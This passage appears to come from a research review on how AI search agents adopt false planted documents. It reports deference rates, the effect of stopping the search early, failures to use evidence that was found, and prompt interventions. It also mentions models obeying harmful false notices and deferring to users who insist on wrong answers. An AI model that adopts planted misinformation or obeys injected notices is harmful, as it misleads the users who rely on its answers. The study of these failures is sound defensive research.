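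The trade review's claim for Orison uses nearly the same words as the question, but the review contains no certificate details or delivery times. One late Orison delivery in March is enough to refute the review, but answering the question takes more evidence. To establish that the answer is Brindle, the agent must check Brindle's certificate and all three of its deliveries, and rule out Tern Alloy, the remaining vendor in the directory.

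### How often five models gave the planted answer

Conditional deference is how often the agent answers with the planted value when the false document is present, counting only tasks it solved in the clean condition. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Fall in points | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
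| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the clean tasks, yet MiMo gave the planted answer much more often. Skill at finding the correct answer therefore doesn't determine how often a model adopts a false one.

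Ten of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, where any valid wrong answer matches the planted one, but these tasks don't explain the result. In the single GPT-5.4 run that the designers used for further tests, the model solved 71 of the other tasks in the clean condition and gave the planted answer to at least 62 of those (87%) in the noisy condition.

The agent program isn't the sole cause either. GPT-5.4's score also fell from 70% to 22% in MiroFlow, a research system with a main agent and a sub-agent. That was a single run with different limits, so it shows that the problem occurs in more than one program, but it doesn't show which program is more resistant.

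### What GPT-5.4 had found before it answered

Every noisy run returned the false document and at least one true record. A run could meet this condition with the vendor directory as its only true record, and the directory contains nothing about certificates or deliveries. Because an agent can see true evidence without having enough of it to settle the question, the designers also counted the runs that returned every document on at least one route.

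| | Clean condition | Noisy condition |
|---|---|---|
| Returned at least one true record | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Returned the false document | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Returned a complete route | 45 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Average number of searches | 7.1 | 4.5 |

The agent searched less and found fewer complete routes when the false document was present. In 58 of the 68 tasks where its answer changed from the correct one to the planted one, the agent found no complete route in the noisy run. This is consistent with the agent stopping its search too soon.

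But a run without a complete route may still contain enough evidence to solve the task. GPT-5.4 solved 81 clean tasks and completed a route in 45 runs, so it must have solved at least 36 tasks without one. It may have combined records from both routes or inferred the answer from incomplete evidence.

The other 10 tasks that flipped to the planted answer did have a complete route. Only 16 noisy runs had one, so at least 63% of those runs ended in the planted answer. There were 87 planted answers in total, so the rate among the 84 runs without a complete route was between 85% and 92%. Finding all the records on a route may have helped, but the agent often gave the planted answer anyway. Sixteen runs are a small sample, and the counts only cover which documents the search returned, so they don't show whether the agent noticed the relevant facts.

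The designers also read three failed runs closely. They chose them to illustrate different situations, so the cases don't show how common each situation is.

In a task about a code name, the agent searched twice and got the same five documents both times. Four were true records, but none connected the experiment to an archive key, which the agent needed to find the name. Both the correct answer, "Blue Heron", and the planted one, "Silver Larch", were still possible. The agent stopped searching and answered "Silver Larch". In the clean condition, it had searched four times and answered correctly.

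Another task asked for a branch with working solar panels, battery storage online in June, and a June power cut repaired in under two hours. The agent found a registry record showing that the planted answer, Brookmere, had its battery under maintenance that month, but still answered "Brookmere".

The third case is an April version of the supplier task. By its seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings had a current certificate and three on-time deliveries. It also had a record of a Rook Machining delivery due at 11:30 that arrived at 12:06. The late delivery appeared again in the ninth search, and the agent still answered "Rook Machining". In the clean condition, it answered correctly after only five searches, so too little searching can't explain this error.

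### Finding a refutation and using it

*DRNoise* separates these failures with a short formula. Start from the point where the agent has seen the false claim but nothing that refutes it. Let $r$ be the probability that it finds a refutation before answering, $\delta_0$ the probability that it gives the planted answer if it doesn't, and $\delta_1$ the probability that it gives the planted answer if it does. The overall probability of the planted answer is then

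$$d = (1-r)\delta_0 + r\delta_1.$$

Two agents can have the same $d$ but need different improvements. In a hypothetical example, the first agent finds a refutation in 20% of runs and gives the planted answer in only 5% of those runs. The second finds a refutation in 90% of runs but still gives the planted answer in 75% of those runs. Both give the planted answer 95% of the time when they find no refutation. The first agent, which needs to search better, has $d = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$. The second, which needs to make better use of what it finds, has $d = 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.77$.

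Estimating $r$ requires a record of when the contrary evidence arrived. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of tests that feed faulty tool outputs to agents, records whether valid counterevidence arrived before the agent first used the faulty output, arrived later, or never arrived. In one type of test, a small interface change, removing a cue to reread the stored data, cut the number of runs with counterevidence in time from 54 of 115 to none. Timing also varied within 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs that had the same fault and agent configuration. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent saw a refutation just because the test made one available.

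### Why a larger search budget may not help

*DRNoise* also includes a proof about how often an agent is certain to find a refutation. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes $m$ stages. For the supplier question, an agent might have to learn Orison's vendor code, find the shipments under that code, and then find the arrival time of the late one. Before each search, the agent stops with probability at most $s$. If it searches, it completes at least one more stage with probability at least $p$. With a budget of $B$ searches,

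$$r \ge \sum_{t=m}^{B} \binom{t-1}{m-1}\alpha^m\beta^{t-m}, \qquad \alpha=(1-s)p, \quad \beta=(1-s)(1-p).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the agent continues and makes progress, and $\beta$ is the chance that it continues but makes none. Each term of the sum is the probability of completing the last stage on search $t$. That takes $m$ successful searches, including the last one, and $t-m$ unsuccessful ones, and the agent must not stop before finishing.

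With three stages, a 0.2 chance of stopping and a 0.5 chance of progress, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.4, and the guaranteed chance of a refutation grows with the budget as follows.

| Search budget | Guaranteed chance of a refutation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 20.2% |
| 10 | 29.3% |
| Unlimited | 29.6% |

Fruitless searches change nothing, so the limit depends only on the agent's chances of advancing (weight 0.4) and stopping (weight 0.2). At each stage, it advances before stopping two times in three. It has to advance three times, so the limit is $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, or about 30%. Halving the chance of stopping would raise the limit to 55%, and making every search productive would raise it to 51%. Beyond ten searches, a larger budget adds almost nothing, because an agent that has already answered can't use it.

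The 30% is a lower bound that an agent can exceed. It doesn't predict how the tested models will perform, since nobody has measured $s$ and $p$ for them. Still, it shows that ample evidence and an unlimited budget don't guarantee a correct answer. In the worst case covered by the proof, an agent with these numbers gives the planted answer 70% of the time, even if it never does so after seeing a refutation.

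GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 4.5 searches, although its limit was 100 search rounds. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a similar case with no planted document. The search agent Search-R1 used two of its six available searches and answered 1631 instead of 1625. It had found when the Dutch founded Philipsburg but hadn't checked whether the French arrived earlier.

The *DRNoise* proof also describes an agent that always searches until it has a complete route, unless it sees a direct claim. It then has a 0.2 chance at each of three stages of stopping and repeating the claim. This agent solves every clean task and never misreads a complete route, yet it gives the planted answer in $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of noisy runs. Early stopping alone could therefore cause many of the failures, although the close reading of the three runs shows that it doesn't cause all of them.

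### Making the true answer easier to reach

The designers tested GPT-5.4 in two settings that required less searching and combining. In the first, they replaced one of the two indirect routes with a report that states the correct answer directly. In the second, they removed the search tool and gave the model all the records at once.

| Setting | Correct answers | Planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with the false document | 12 of 100 | 68 of the 81 tasks solved in the clean run |
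| Search, with the false document and a direct true report | 63 of 100 | 29 of the same 81 tasks |
| All records supplied, with the false document | 91 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| All records supplied, without the false document | 100 of 100 | – |

When GPT-5.4 was shown all the documents, it could usually tell that the false one was wrong. It got only 9 of the 100 tasks wrong in this setting, so it must have correctly answered at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had previously switched to the planted answer. Inability to understand the records therefore does not explain most of the original failures.

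Supplying all the evidence removes the search loop, as in the oracle tests that put gold text in the prompt. It also gives the model both routes, which few noisy runs can have found. Either difference could have raised the score, so the increase does not establish that early stopping caused those failures.

Missing evidence seems to be only part of the explanation. At least 63% of the runs that found a complete route by searching still ended in the planted answer, compared with 8% when the model received all the records directly. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the 16 tasks may have been unusually hard, but if missing records had been the only problem, the complete-route runs should have done much better.

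A model can also fail when it is given all the evidence and doesn't need to search. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models short sets of conflicting passages. GPT-5 correctly answered 61.5% of the misinformation questions, which averaged 2.7 passages per sample, and 43.6% of the questions where the passages led to conflicting conclusions through different chains of reasoning. The 91% in *DRNoise* may partly reflect how clearly its records settle each question. A record of a late delivery logically rules out Orison, but a reader comparing a scientific abstract with a well-written false one may have much less basis for choosing between them.

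The effect of adding a direct true report is hard to interpret for another reason. In the ordinary noisy condition, the only document that directly answers the question is false. Adding a true report gives the agent two direct answers that contradict each other. An agent that picked one at random, without checking the underlying records, would be right about half the time. The rise from 12 to 63 correct answers could therefore come largely from having a second answer to choose, with little or no extra verification.

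### Does the apparent source matter?

If an agent weighs a claim's credibility, changing the claim's apparent source should change how often the agent adopts it. *DRNoise* presents the same false answer in three forms.

| Form of the false document | Correct answers | Conditional deference | Runs that retrieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, anonymous forum post | 35 of 100 | 54.3% | 99 of 100 |
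| Trade review | 12 of 100 | 84.0% | 100 of 100 |
| Official audit report | 12 of 100 | 82.7% | 94 of 100 |

The agent retrieved the forum post almost every time, so a failure to find it does not explain why the agent followed it less often. The post was both anonymous and hedged, and either feature could be the reason. An official audit report was no more persuasive than a trade review, perhaps because the review was already persuasive enough.

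Zhu and colleagues varied the source's authority and the document's style separately in their deep-research experiments. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when it came from a high-authority institution, 57.7% for medium authority and 46.2% for low authority. Style made a larger difference. Documents written like scientific papers led to adoption in 61.0% of reports, blogs in 53.0%, news articles in 44.0% and social media posts in 37.5%.

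These results are evidence that trust plays a part, because the agents responded to how credible a document looked. They don't rule out early stopping, though, because a hedged post might prompt an agent to search again, which would give it more chances to find a refutation. Search counts for each version would help separate the explanations.

### Telling the agent to verify

The designers of *DRNoise* also added one of three instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt.

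| Added instruction | Correct answers | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 100 | 84.0% |
| Generic: check that the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28 of 100 | 69.1% |
| Verify: don't treat an answer stated in a summary as authoritative, and follow the records if they conflict with it | 67 of 100 | 19.8% |
| Enforce: cite at least two record-level documents that together support the answer | 64 of 100 | 21.0% |

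The generic instruction addresses early stopping most directly, because it tells the agent not to settle for the first plausible answer. It helped much less than the "verify" instruction, which tells the agent how to weigh summaries against records. This suggests that the agent's main problem was what it accepted as proof. An agent that considers the trade review good evidence can follow the generic instruction and still answer "Orison Fabrication". But the "verify" instruction also tells the agent to look for records, so its success could come partly from longer searches.

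Both of the stronger instructions include a warning about summaries that state an answer directly. In these tasks the summary is always the false document, so the warning identifies it. The designers rightly treat the instructions as tests of whether the agent can recover, not as fair tests of a defence. In ordinary use, an agent wouldn't know in advance which kind of document was wrong, and a rule against relying on summaries could make it reject true ones.

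A general warning also helped only partly in the deep-research experiments. Zhu and colleagues told agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until other reliable evidence confirmed it. In DeerFlow, the rate at which agents adopted the false conclusion fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

### Misplaced trust or an early end to the search?

The evidence for early stopping is the shorter searches, the loss of complete routes and the 91 correct answers with all the evidence supplied. *DeepRewind* (2026) adds some support by testing a system that checks a research agent's conclusions before the agent commits to them, and can undo earlier commitments. With GPT-4o, the share of runs that avoided adopting an injected claim without independent support rose by an average of 29.5 percentage points. This measures commitments made during the research, so it doesn't directly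 show how many final answers would improve.

The evidence for misplaced trust comes from the runs that ended in the planted answer after a complete route or a clear refutation had appeared. An agent can also adopt a false claim while searching at least as much as usual, as GPT-5 did in the synthetic web. Shah and Ozgur found failures there after one or two calls and after very long searches, and the models were still highly confident when wrong.

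Making a product more prominent can affect whether agents choose it, not only whether they see it. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents on shopping sites that steer customers towards certain products. Making one product more prominent raised the number of runs in which an agent visited its page from 45 to all 60, and raised purchases from 0 to 48. Exposure alone can't explain the rise in purchases, because the agent had often seen the product before without buying it. The same agents also stopped searching early. In all 50 failed runs on the harder version, GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first of 88 pages of results.

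The two explanations overlap, since an agent may stop searching because it trusts the claim. If GPT-5.4 reads the trade review, considers the matter settled and answers, trust caused it to stop early. If it would have stopped after four or five searches regardless of what it read, the cause is its search habits. The clean runs are evidence against a fixed habit, because the same agent searched longer when no document offered a direct answer. But a shorter search doesn't prove that the agent judged the review reliable. It could also stop as soon as it finds anything in the form of an answer.

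Other experiments show that a model's actions can differ from its stated judgements. The open-weight models tested in *Beyond Belief* (2026) carried out 93% to 99% of the harmful requests in false notices, and how credible they rated a notice made no significant difference. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in agents whose search tool had failed. The agents called 97% to 100% of the useless results useless, but after five in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of the questions. If agents can keep searching with a source they have judged useless, an early stop isn't reliable evidence that they have judged a source good.

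Zhu and colleagues similarly found that models could recognise documents as misleading when that was their only task, but often didn't apply the same scrutiny while researching something else. They kept a false document only if five models with search access had all classified it as misleading. The research agents, which ran on three of the same models, still adopted the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports.

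To measure the two causes separately, an evaluator could replay a run from just before the agent answers. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) does this for scientific investigations. The experimenters cut 43 recorded sessions just before the agent committed to a diagnosis and gave the same records to seven models, with varying amounts of evidence and guidance. A similar test on *DRNoise* could stop GPT-5.4 just before it answers "Orison Fabrication" and compare three continuations: the agent answers at once, it must search again, or its next search result shows Orison's late delivery. If the agent changes its answer only when it sees the late delivery, it had lacked evidence against that answer. If it still answers "Orison Fabrication" even after seeing the late delivery, it failed to use the evidence.

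## At which stage is correct evidence lost?

The replay test proposed for *DRNoise* would change what an agent sees just before it answers. Most evaluators use a simpler method. They read the record of a finished run, called a trace, and label the evidence that appeared at each stage. The labels show the last stage that the correct evidence reached. To learn whether losing the evidence caused the wrong answer, an evaluator has to restore it at the stage where it was lost and run the agent again.

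### Separate scores for the retriever and the generator

*RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) develops labels for simple systems that search once and write an answer from the passages they find. A language model splits the system's answer and a reference answer into single factual claims, then checks which claims each passage supports. If the reference answer makes five claims and the passages support four of them, the retriever's claim recall is 80%. Its context precision is the share of passages that support at least one reference claim.

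Six more scores describe the generator, the model that writes the answer.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Context utilisation | Of the reference claims that the passages support, the share that appear in the answer |
| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the passages support |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Share of the answer's claims that are wrong but have support in a passage that also supports a reference claim |
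| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Share that are wrong but have support in a passage that supports no reference claim |
| Hallucination | Share that are wrong and have no support in any passage |
| Self-knowledge | Share that are right and have no support in any passage |

Ru and colleagues tested two retrievers with four generators on 4,162 questions. Replacing BM25 with a dense retriever, E5-Mistral, raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%. With GPT-4 as the generator, context utilisation hardly changed (from 61.4% to 60.4%), and F1, computed here on claims instead of words, rose from 50.3% to 52.7%. As a rough division of the losses, BM25 missed 26% of the reference claims, and GPT-4 left out 39% of those it received, or about another 29% of the total.

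Two annotators compared the same 280 pairs of answers. The overall score correlated with their preferences at 0.62, close to the correlation of 0.70 between the annotators. This supports the overall score, but the check did not test whether the separate scores identify the right cause of an error.

Ru and colleagues conclude that open models tend to trust the context blindly, because more of their wrong claims matched something in the retrieved passages. With BM25, relevant noise sensitivity was 34.3% for the open model Mixtral and 26.2% for GPT-4. But a wrong claim that matches a passage may have come from the model's memory, and the score would still count it as copied.

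### Labelling every search result

An agent that searches repeatedly leaves a longer trace. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 100 hard questions with each of three commercial search services, using the same prompt and the same tool for opening pages. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then read the title and snippet for each web address that a search had returned, plus the page text if GPT-5.4 had opened the page. It judged whether the text GPT-5.4 had seen was enough to answer the question correctly, and whether it contradicted the correct answer.

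One of the two researchers checked 180 of these labels without seeing which service had returned the result. Six cases were unclear, and the researcher agreed with Kimi on 164 of the other 174 (94.3%). The check covered the general labels for support, contradiction and unusable content, but not the labels that record whether the support was in the snippet or in the opened page.

| Number of questions, out of 100 | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
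|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Support in the search results before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Support only after the agent opened a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| At least one contradicting snippet | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Wrong, although the text of the correct answer appeared somewhere | 57 | 56 | 53 |

The three services gave the agent different evidence but led to almost the same number of correct answers, although with 100 questions the intervals still allow a difference of nine or ten. Brave returned about three times as much snippet text as Firecrawl, so its lead in supporting snippets may be due as much to the extra text as to better search.

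The stricter label gives a much smaller figure than the last row, which seems to show that the agent overlooked the answer on more than half the questions. Among questions that had a supporting snippet, the agent answered wrongly on 16 of 30 with Brave and on 8 of 16 with each of the other services. One question asks how often the singer Blake Shelton won as a coach on *The Voice* between 2015 and 2023. The answer is 5, a character that can appear in a snippet for unrelated reasons. One snippet did list the five winning seasons, but others near it repeated his lifetime total of nine wins, and the agent answered 9.

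The stricter label can also miss support. With Firecrawl, Kimi had found no supporting result for at least 15 of the 26 questions the agent answered correctly. The agent may have answered those from its training or by combining several pages, or Kimi may have missed a supporting result. Because Kimi judged each address separately, it would have found no support in a case like the supplier question, where no single record states the answer.

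Selvam and Ghosh also recorded which pages the agent opened. With Brave, it opened a supporting page on only 3 of the 30 questions with supporting snippets. It still answered 11 of the other 27 correctly, presumably because the snippet was often enough. The agent chose which pages to open, so the counts don't show what would have happened if it had opened more, and Selvam and Ghosh therefore present them as descriptive.

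### A retrieved document may be one the agent never read

People have already marked the gold documents in BrowseComp-Plus, so evaluators need no model to label the search results. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on this benchmark with the same retriever. It classed an error as a retrieval gap if no gold document had appeared in the results, and as a utilisation gap if at least one had. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6.

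The clearest result comes from 366 questions on which some agents found a gold document and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Finding a gold document was therefore almost a requirement for a correct answer.

The utilisation gap is harder to interpret because, here too, a document counted as retrieved even if the agent had seen only its first 512 tokens. The gap therefore includes cases where the agent did not read the correct evidence, as well as cases where it read the evidence but did not believe it or reasoned badly from it.

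The split between retrieval and utilisation errors also depends on whether unfinished runs are counted. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context was full. Retrieval gaps made up 56.9% of its errors with these runs included and 39.0% without them, so excluding them changes the main problem from retrieval to utilisation. Figures from Liu and colleagues imply that about 62% of the unfinished runs had found no gold document, which would explain the drop. They instead attribute it to unfinished runs often having retrieved gold documents already, but excluding such runs would have raised the share of retrieval gaps.

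*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to label whether a model uses the evidence it retrieves. It counts supporting evidence as used if the evidence appears in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds of its retrieval. On BrowseComp-Plus, the rate of use was between 24.7% and 32.2% for four models. This rate also doesn't show whether the evidence affected the answer, because a model can be influenced by a passage it doesn't mention, or mention one that makes no difference to its answer.

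### Restoring the evidence and continuing the run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no label on a finished trace can distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They cite work classifying failures in multi-agent systems, in which the same verification failures often appeared in successful runs. Having a model read the trace and name the decisive step doesn't solve the problem. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that the best such judges are about 14% accurate on one benchmark.

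Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose instead restoring a run to an intermediate state, changing only what the agent sees of its history, and letting it continue. The evaluator must also check that a restored run continues as the original did when nothing is changed. They demonstrate the need for this check with 24 saved states in a benchmark where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The five restored copies of each state agreed with one another, but at a 20% tool failure rate they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved states omitted the position in the random sequence that determined when a tool failed, and restoring that position removed every difference. Final scores were the same throughout, so comparing only scores would have missed the error. They did not test whether such differences would change the behaviour of a real model.

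Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, used labels and an intervention in one study. Their search tool retrieves pages, filters and reranks them, and extracts a few passages for the agent to read. In traces of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, 42.7% of the supporting passages reached the extraction step but never reached the agent, although document recall would have counted their pages as found.

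They then replayed each run up to the first response that left out a supporting passage. From there, they continued the run twice, once with the original response and once with a response in which an omitted supporting passage replaced a returned passage from the same page. The query, the pages and the number of passages stayed the same.

The replacement raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and cut later searches by 64.0% when the original response contained no supporting passage, but it brought no net gain when the response already contained one. An evaluator who relied on the 42.7% figure alone would therefore overestimate the benefit of repairing the extraction step, because many omitted passages made no difference to the outcome.

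### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) reports the most detailed set of interventions, also on BrowseComp-Plus. The false claim in these experiments is the tested model's own earlier answer. The researchers asked each model the questions closed-book, kept the wrong answers, and asked those questions again with the wrong answer already in the conversation. For example, the open model Nemotron answered one question with the Field Museum of Natural History, when the correct answer was the Fort Smith Museum of History.

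Adopting the replayed answer means something different from adopting a false tool result. A planted document, such as the trade review in *DRNoise*, has an apparent source and competes with other search results. The replayed answer has no source, and the model was already inclined to give it, so a model that repeats it may be deferring to the conversation or making the same mistake again. Because the tool's output is true here, as in an oracle run, adoption in this study measures failure to correct an earlier answer, not over-trust in a tool.

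The main study removed searching altogether. Four open models received one of four kinds of evidence:

- none
- neutral, meaning passages, probably on topic, that contained neither the correct answer nor the model's wrong one
- partial, meaning passages from evidence documents that did not contain the text of the correct answer
- complete, meaning passages from the evidence documents, including one with the text of the correct answer.

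The complete evidence ran to at most 3,000 words, and the neutral and partial versions were within 10% of its length. Pagadala and colleagues combined each kind of evidence with four versions of the conversation: no earlier answer, a hedged guess by the assistant, a confident answer by the assistant, and a user who was certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. They had selected the questions using the combination with no evidence and no earlier answer. The other 15 combinations gave 26,665 test cases on 709 questions.

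The table shows how often each model repeated its wrong answer after the confident wording.

| Model | No evidence | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 95.4% | 37.9% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma | 94.8% | 50.0% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | 71.6% | 63.0% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron | 96.6% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 27.5% |

The differences in the neutral column partly reflect how readily the models decline to answer. Across all wordings, Gemma declined in 57.8% of the neutral cases and Nemotron in 0.6%.

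With complete evidence, three of the models almost always corrected the error. Nemotron often did not, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% without the earlier answer to 57.2% with it. It read the same passages in the same order in both conditions, so the loss of 16.1 points (95% interval 12.2 to 19.9) comes from how it used the evidence, not from retrieval or delivery. Of the 523 questions, Nemotron answered 102 correctly only without the earlier answer and 18 correctly only with it. In 82 of the 102 losses, it returned to its earlier wrong answer.

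The user's insistence lowered accuracy more, by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Nemotron usually repeated the wrong answer from the conversation, but of the 67 correct answers that gpt-oss lost, 34 became refusals and only 19 became the wrong answer. A developer who saw only the fall in accuracy might try to make gpt-oss less deferential, even though its more common problem was excessive caution. The request for confirmation may have prompted some of the refusals, since a model that can't confirm a claim may say so.

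The 16.1 points are only part of Nemotron's difficulty with evidence. With the complete passages in context and no earlier answer, it still failed on 140 of the 523 questions. Some of these failures may be due to missing information in the passages. Pagadala and colleagues required them to contain the text of the correct answer, which doesn't guarantee that they establish every step leading to it.

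### Following the evidence through a search

For the search runs, Pagadala and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a tool that returned five results per search, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open any page and had 20 rounds of tool calls, after which it had to answer without tools.

In initial observed runs on 100 questions, including a hedged version of the wrong answer in the conversation raised the share of runs that ended in that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. The traces suggest different causes for the two models. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended in the wrong answer, eight had the gold page in their search results but only three opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs found the gold page.

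Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20 while the wrong answer was still in the conversation. Averaged over the two agents, recall of gold documents rose by 8.6 points (interval 3.4 to 14.0), but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (−5.0 to 6.0). The share of runs in which the agent opened a gold page changed by −1.0 point (−7.0 to 5.0). The longer lists contained more of the right pages, but there is no sign that the agents opened them more often, which suggests that correct evidence is lost between listing a page and reading it.

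The interval still allows a gain of up to six points, and the result concerns longer lists, not better retrievers. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with a dense retriever on the same benchmark, accuracy rose by 7 to 21 points. *RagChecker* had already shown that longer lists have limited value, since going from 5 to 20 passages raised claim recall from 61.5% to 77.6% but F1 only from 51.7% to 53.4%.

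Pagadala and colleagues then controlled the evidence directly, on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one condition, they put the gold page at the top of the first search results. In another, they put the decisive passage in the system message, the instructions the model reads before the conversation, and still let the agent search. In a third, they put a neutral passage in the system message instead. Where the table gives two percentages, the first is for runs without the earlier wrong answer and the second is for runs with it.

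| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source in ordinary search | 24% and 32% | 19% and 8% |
| Opened a decisive source with the gold page listed first | 40% and 36% | 38% and 46% |
| Accuracy gain from listing the gold page first, compared with ordinary search | 22.0 points (6.0 to 38.0) | 10.0 points (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Accuracy gain from delivering the decisive passage, compared with the neutral one | 51.0 points (35.4 to 66.0) | 22.4 points (7.7 to 40.0) |

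Even when the gold page was listed first, the agent opened no decisive source in more than half of the runs, so a low rank can't explain these misses. The preview may have been at fault, or the agent may have chosen the wrong pages. The agent may also have had no reason to open the gold page so early. In the question about an author's number of publications, for example, the author's web page looks relevant only to an agent that has already worked out who the author is. Ranking still had some effect, since listing the page first raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points.

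Putting the decisive passage directly in the model's context skips both ranking and opening. With that passage, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of its 50 runs and searched about half as often. The extra text can't account for the gains, because the neutral passage was in the same place. Most of Qwen3.5's failures in ordinary search on these questions therefore arose before the decisive passage reached its context.

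Nemotron also kept searching until it had used all 20 rounds in 19 of its 51 completed runs with the decisive passage, and then returned no text when asked for an answer. The other 32 runs produced 21 correct answers, 5 readable responses that were not correct, and 6 responses without an answer that the scorer could read. Most of the failures therefore happened because the model did not finish, which a better retriever would not fix. The component to examine is the one that decides when to stop searching and makes the model answer.

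Nemotron had answered correctly in 93 of 104 attempts when given the same passages and questions without a search tool. The loop is the most likely reason for the difference, but the position of the passages may have contributed. In the test without the tool, the passages were in the user's message. When Pagadala and colleagues moved them to a system message for nine of the questions, correct answers fell from 31 to 24 of 36, partly because of strict scoring.

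Runs without answers can also make an agent look resistant to a false claim. In the smaller set of questions, Nemotron never gave the earlier wrong answer in 25 ordinary search runs, compared with 21 times in 100 in the observed runs. But 68% of the ordinary search runs had no readable answer, and several settings differed between the two experiments, so the zero is poor evidence that Nemotron resisted the claim.

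### Why a useful repair can seem to do little

An intervention on one stage can raise accuracy only as far as the later stages allow. If an agent can answer correctly only after opening the right page, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{listed}) \times P(\text{opened} \mid \text{listed}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{opened}).$$

Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives an accuracy of 16%. If the page is always listed, accuracy rises to 32%. If instead the agent always opens a listed page, accuracy rises to 40%. Making both repairs raises it to 80%, a gain of 64 points, compared with 16 and 24 points for the separate repairs. A small gain from better ranking therefore doesn't show that ranking is good enough, and an evaluator who tests one repair at a time may reject two that work well together.

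### What 25 or 26 questions can establish

Pagadala and colleagues ran each agent once per question in each condition. The intervals for the effect of listing the gold page first are about 30 points wide, and Nemotron's includes zero. The effects of delivering the decisive passage are large enough to be clear despite this, but their exact size is uncertain.

The experiment used only questions that the model had already answered wrongly and that had a decisive and a neutral excerpt, both of which had passed a machine review. Questions whose evidence fits into a short excerpt may be easier to settle than typical ones, so the gains from giving the model the decisive excerpt could be smaller on the full benchmark. No person independently checked that the excerpts were sufficient. If the review accepted some that were not, the resulting errors would count as failures to use good evidence.

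Delivering a passage beat listing its page by 34.7 points for Qwen3.5 and 18.0 points for Nemotron, but having to open the listed page is only one possible reason. The delivered passage is also shorter than the page, arrives before the first search, and is part of the system message, which a model may treat as more authoritative than a search result.

Each of these runs also started from the beginning, whereas Qian and colleagues ran continuations from a shared point. The results therefore show how much delivery helps on average over the selected questions, but not which of the original failures happened because the agent never saw the passage.

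## When is following a tool's output over-trust?

Developers give a model tools because its own answers are often wrong. An agent that changes its answer after a search is usually doing what its developers intended, so adopting a false result can be a reasonable mistake. The mistake is over-trust only if the agent had better reason to reject the result than to accept it.

Whether it did depends partly on the tool. Suppose an agent gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.1, and the tool then returns B. Let $r$ be the probability that the tool is right, and suppose that half of its errors land on B. If B is true, the tool returns B with probability $r$. If A is true, it returns B with probability $(1-r)/2$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A are then

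$$\frac{0.1 \times r}{0.6 \times (1-r)/2} = \frac{r}{3(1-r)}.$$

If the tool is right 95% of the time, the odds favour B by about 6 to 1, and the agent should switch. If it is right half the time, they favour A by 3 to 1, and the agent should keep its answer. The two answers are equally likely when the tool is right 75% of the time.

The kind of error the tool makes also matters. If only 1% of its errors were B, the odds would favour B by about 17 to 1 even with the tool that is right half the time, because it would rarely return B by mistake. If the agent had given B almost no probability before consulting the tool, it should reject that answer from nearly any tool.

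### Three standards for over-trust

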